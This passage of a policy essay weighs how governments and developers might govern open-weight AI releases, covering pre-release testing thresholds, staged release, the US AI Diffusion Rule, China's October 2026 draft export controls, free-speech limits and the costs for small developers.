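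This reasoning is sound, but it produces no number that an outsider could check. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" by the developer, and a company under commercial pressure could sincerely persuade itself that its model belonged in the green zone. Tse and colleagues also recommend third-party audits for models stronger than the best closed ones, but open models have seldom been that strong, so the audits would seldom apply. Models well below the frontier would face only simplified checks, even if they were the strongest that attackers could run unobserved.

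*Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations, puts more of the burden on developers. It proposes opening a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be effectively reduced, and having outside experts and safety institutes define the thresholds. One reason is that companies' standards currently differ so much that one may freely publish a model another would consider too dangerous to open. Another is that outsiders often cannot verify a company's safety framework. Meta, for example, published the weights of its most advanced models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own framework.

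The effect of a check before release depends heavily on whether the developer must prove that a model is safe or the regulator must prove that it is dangerous. Zhang reports that in February 2026, after extensive tests, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction. If developers of open models had to rule out such help, a regulator might have to refuse almost every strong model. If the regulator had to prove danger, it would approve models whose dangers the tests had missed.

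A workable rule could lie between these positions. The developer would have to attack its own model in specified ways and show that the modified versions stayed below a set score. The authority could refuse permission if any version reached that score or if the tests were poor, but not merely because some doubt remained. Some dangerous models would still pass, but developers would know in advance what they had to show, and the authority could lower the permitted score as evidence of real attacks accumulated.

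### Releasing a model in stages

Staged release is an alternative to publishing the weights immediately or keeping them private. The developer may first give the model to a few security teams, then offer hosted access to the public, and publish the weights last. Tse and colleagues present Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example.

Z.ai helped write the framework, so this is a company's favourable account of its own release. The steps came in a sensible order, but the weights were public within a few weeks of Z.ai's release statement on 14 August, which gave software makers little time to find and repair flaws. Tse and colleagues do not place GLM-5.3 in any of their zones. Given its weak safeguards and its ability to build exploits, it is hard to see how it met the condition for the green zone.

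A stage in a staged release adds safety only if its results can stop the next stage. A developer that announces the publication date in advance has only delayed the release, which gives defenders time but helps them only if they know what to look for. A rule on staged release should specify which result would halt the release, such as a set number of working exploits, and who decides whether that result has occurred.

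Hosted access is the safer intermediate stage, because the developer keeps the weights. Some research and some hospitals need the weights themselves, and a developer could give them to approved users only. That protects the model for as long as every user keeps the files safe. Suppose each user has a 1% chance of leaking them, independently of the others. With ten users, the chance of at least one leak is about 10%. With a hundred it is much higher:

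1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

Gated downloads therefore suit a small group for a short time, but they are a poor permanent solution for a model that is too dangerous to publish.

Developers might one day release most of a model and hold back the dangerous part. Tse and colleagues describe research on training selected abilities into separate modules, which the developer can leave out of the published weights. A university could then have a model that was good at languages and mathematics but weak in virology. Researchers have shown the method working only in small models, and it would help less with hacking, where useful and dangerous skills overlap.

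### The US export rule and its exemption for published weights

Governments have tried to control weights through export law, which requires a company to get a licence before it sends certain technology abroad. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered advanced chips and the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. The rule did not control published weights. The department said that, for the time being, the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks.

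The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the strongest open-weight model. This makes sense, because a foreign government has no need to steal a model weaker than one it can download. But each stronger open release would also have exempted more closed models from control.

The rule also covered weights that developers in other countries trained on US-controlled hardware, unless they published them. According to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, this had the side effect of giving countries outside the circle of close US allies a reason to treat open release as an "escape hatch". A developer could avoid the licence by publishing the weights, which nobody can reverse.

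The Commerce Department announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, so nobody knows how many developers would have published for this reason. European lawmakers still risk creating a similar incentive if they attach duties to closed models and exempt open ones.

The United States applied export controls to particular models in June 2026. As Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, including those inside the United States, access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional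 safeguards.

*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary published by Foreign Policy In Focus, concludes that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities remained available elsewhere. The legal affairs site Lawfare notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as a model any company could download and run, regardless of borders. Lawfare treats this as a direct response, but Z.ai must have trained the model well before 12 June, so the order can have influenced only the timing and the advertising. GLM-5.2 also trailed the best closed models at hacking, so it was not an equal substitute for the models customers had lost.

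Both models were hosted, so Anthropic could switch them off and on again. No order could have switched off the open-weight GLM-5.2. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but only if they are applied at the right points. For the weights themselves, the last such point is before publication. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, note that the United States has no legal tools for regulating weights once they are published.

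### China's draft controls of October 2026

China matters more than any other country here, because its companies publish most of the strongest open models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. The options reportedly included barring public release. In August, Cheung and Wang judged that Beijing was moving towards a three-tier system, with free release for basic models, a security review for frontier models and domestic use only for the most sensitive.

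The draft that followed was milder. On 16 October China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports, with public comment open until 15 November. The draft would restrict exports of models above two trillion parameters, according to *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) from the business news site Caixin (财新网). Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, explains in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026) that the draft would also prohibit exports of models trained on the country's "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size.

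The draft also names specific abilities. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson listed AI-driven generation of malicious code among the prohibited technologies and AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities among the restricted ones. The ministry worries that terrorists and other non-state groups could obtain such tools. These categories address misuse much more directly than anything in the CRA.

Open release would still be easy in most cases. The draft excludes technology that is already public, and developers who want to publish a restricted technology would receive an automatic licence almost as soon as they file. It is less clear how the draft would treat a general model that can also write malicious code. If officials considered the model itself a prohibited technology, its developer could not publish it at all. If they applied the ban only to specialised tools, the developer could publish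 the model under an automatic licence.

Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. The ministry asks mainly for the names of the exporter and recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected price. This form suits a sale to one foreign customer better than a file that anyone can download. The ministry does not ask for safety test results, so it learns of a planned release but not whether the model is dangerous.

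The draft controls technology that leaves China, so it does not cover foreign users' access to a model hosted there. Installing a restricted model on foreign servers requires a licence, which is easier to get if the Chinese company owns the servers. A foreign criminal could therefore get help from a hosted Chinese model without triggering any control, although the provider could at least watch for abuse.

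CNAS describes the draft as a potential shift away from China's long embrace of open weights. Yuyuan Tantian disputes this, reporting that DeepSeek and MiniMax both registered under the interim rules and then released models openly. Both accounts can be right, because the current terms are lenient, but a ministry that already receives a filing before each release could tighten them much faster than a government that has to pass a new law.

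The table compares these approaches.

| Approach | Who decides | Main evidence | What triggers stricter treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRA, Article 32 | Manufacturer or notified body | Tests of the product's own security | The type of product |
| Tse and colleagues' framework | Developer, with outside audits for the strongest models | Attacks on modified versions of the model | Red and yellow lines, set lower for open weights |
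| *Beyond the Binary* | Developer, using thresholds set by outside experts | Evidence that risks can be reduced | Lack of credible evidence |
| US rule of January 2025 | Commerce Department | Computing power used in training | 10^26 operations, for closed models only |
| China's draft | Commerce Ministry | The exporter's filing | Two trillion parameters, sensitive training data or listed abilities |

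Neither China's threshold nor the AI Act's measures danger well. The imaginary model from the previous section had a trillion parameters, half of China's limit, but its training used enough computing power to exceed the AI Act's threshold. The tests that come closest to measuring danger appear in voluntary proposals.

### Free speech

Requiring a licence to publish is sensitive in any democracy. US courts have protected software source code as speech, including in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals case about export controls on encryption. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026), Vagle considers it unclear whether weights are also speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way.

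The case for protecting weights as speech is weaker than the case for protecting source code. Programmers read code to learn how something works, but hardly anyone can learn an idea by reading billions of numbers. A developer who is barred from releasing weights can also still describe its methods and argue about them in public. People do learn ideas from reading reports, so an order to withhold a test report that contains hazardous information needs more justification than an order to withhold weights.

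US law on film censorship shows what protections might look like. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required a censor to decide quickly, to bear the burden of proof and to go promptly to court if it wanted to stop a film. An AI authority could work under similar rules, with a deadline of perhaps 60 days. Granting permission automatically if the authority misses the deadline would protect speech, but an understaffed office could then let a dangerous model through. A court could extend the deadline for models that exceeded the permitted score in the developer's own tests.

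The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects freedom of expression and scientific research, but allows limits that are laid down in law, necessary and proportionate. Requiring a licence for every model would probably fail that test, though requiring one only for models that had shown a specified dangerous ability would be much more likely to pass.

### Barriers for small developers

A large company can pay for tests and lawyers more easily than a university can. Requiring a licence could therefore protect the companies that are already ahead, which is one reason to be suspicious when they ask for regulation.

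Computing costs are a minor part of this problem. In the earlier worked example, specialist training took a tiny fraction of the original computing power, so a developer that can afford to train a frontier model can afford several such tests. Expert staff and delay would cost more, and a queue at a small public office could badly hurt a start-up. The CRA sets a modest precedent for easing this burden by requiring lower assessment fees for small companies.

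Requiring a licence from everyone who fine-tunes an existing model would stop thousands of harmless projects. The original model's licence should therefore cover ordinary modifications. This is possible only if the authority has assessed the most dangerous version that someone could plausibly make from the model. Anyone who added a substantial new dangerous capability would need a separate check.

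### Releases from other countries

A European licence would not stop a company outside Europe from uploading a model to a server that Europeans can reach. The commentary site Just Security similarly argues that export controls may gain time but are unlikely to determine who leads in AI while open releases and developer communities spread innovation around the world.

Foreign competition is a weaker argument against a test than against a ban. If a test finds something dangerous, holding the model back still has some value until an equally capable one is available. That may take only months, but defenders can use the time, as they did with Claude Mythos Preview.

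China's draft also weakens the assumption that foreign releases will always be beyond any government's reach. Beijing now requires a filing before some open releases, and European and American officials share its stated worry about malicious code. The governments could agree on a short list of tests without agreeing on anything else about AI. So far the Chinese filing serves Beijing's security and trade interests, and there is no sign that anyone abroad sees its contents.

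### Who gains power over releases

Open weights let universities, small companies and poorer countries use and study strong models without asking a large company's permission. A licensing authority would reduce that independence. It could favour national champions, refuse a model for political reasons or respond to pressure from competitors that sell closed models.

The June 2026 order gives some support to this worry. One letter from a government department led a company to cut off two models for users worldwide, most of whom had done nothing wrong. A European hospital that relied on one of these hosted models would have lost access overnight, while a hospital running downloaded weights could have kept using its model.

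A law could limit the danger by letting the authority decide only whether a model exceeds a published threshold for a listed ability. The authority would have to give reasons, and the developer could appeal to a court. The law could also deny the authority any power over models that hospitals and businesses already use, since an order against those models would do little to stop attackers anyway.

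Leaving the decision to developers also concentrates power. Z.ai decided when to publish GLM-5.3, subject to any requirements from its own government. Firefox's makers and the hospitals that attackers might target with the model had no formal say.
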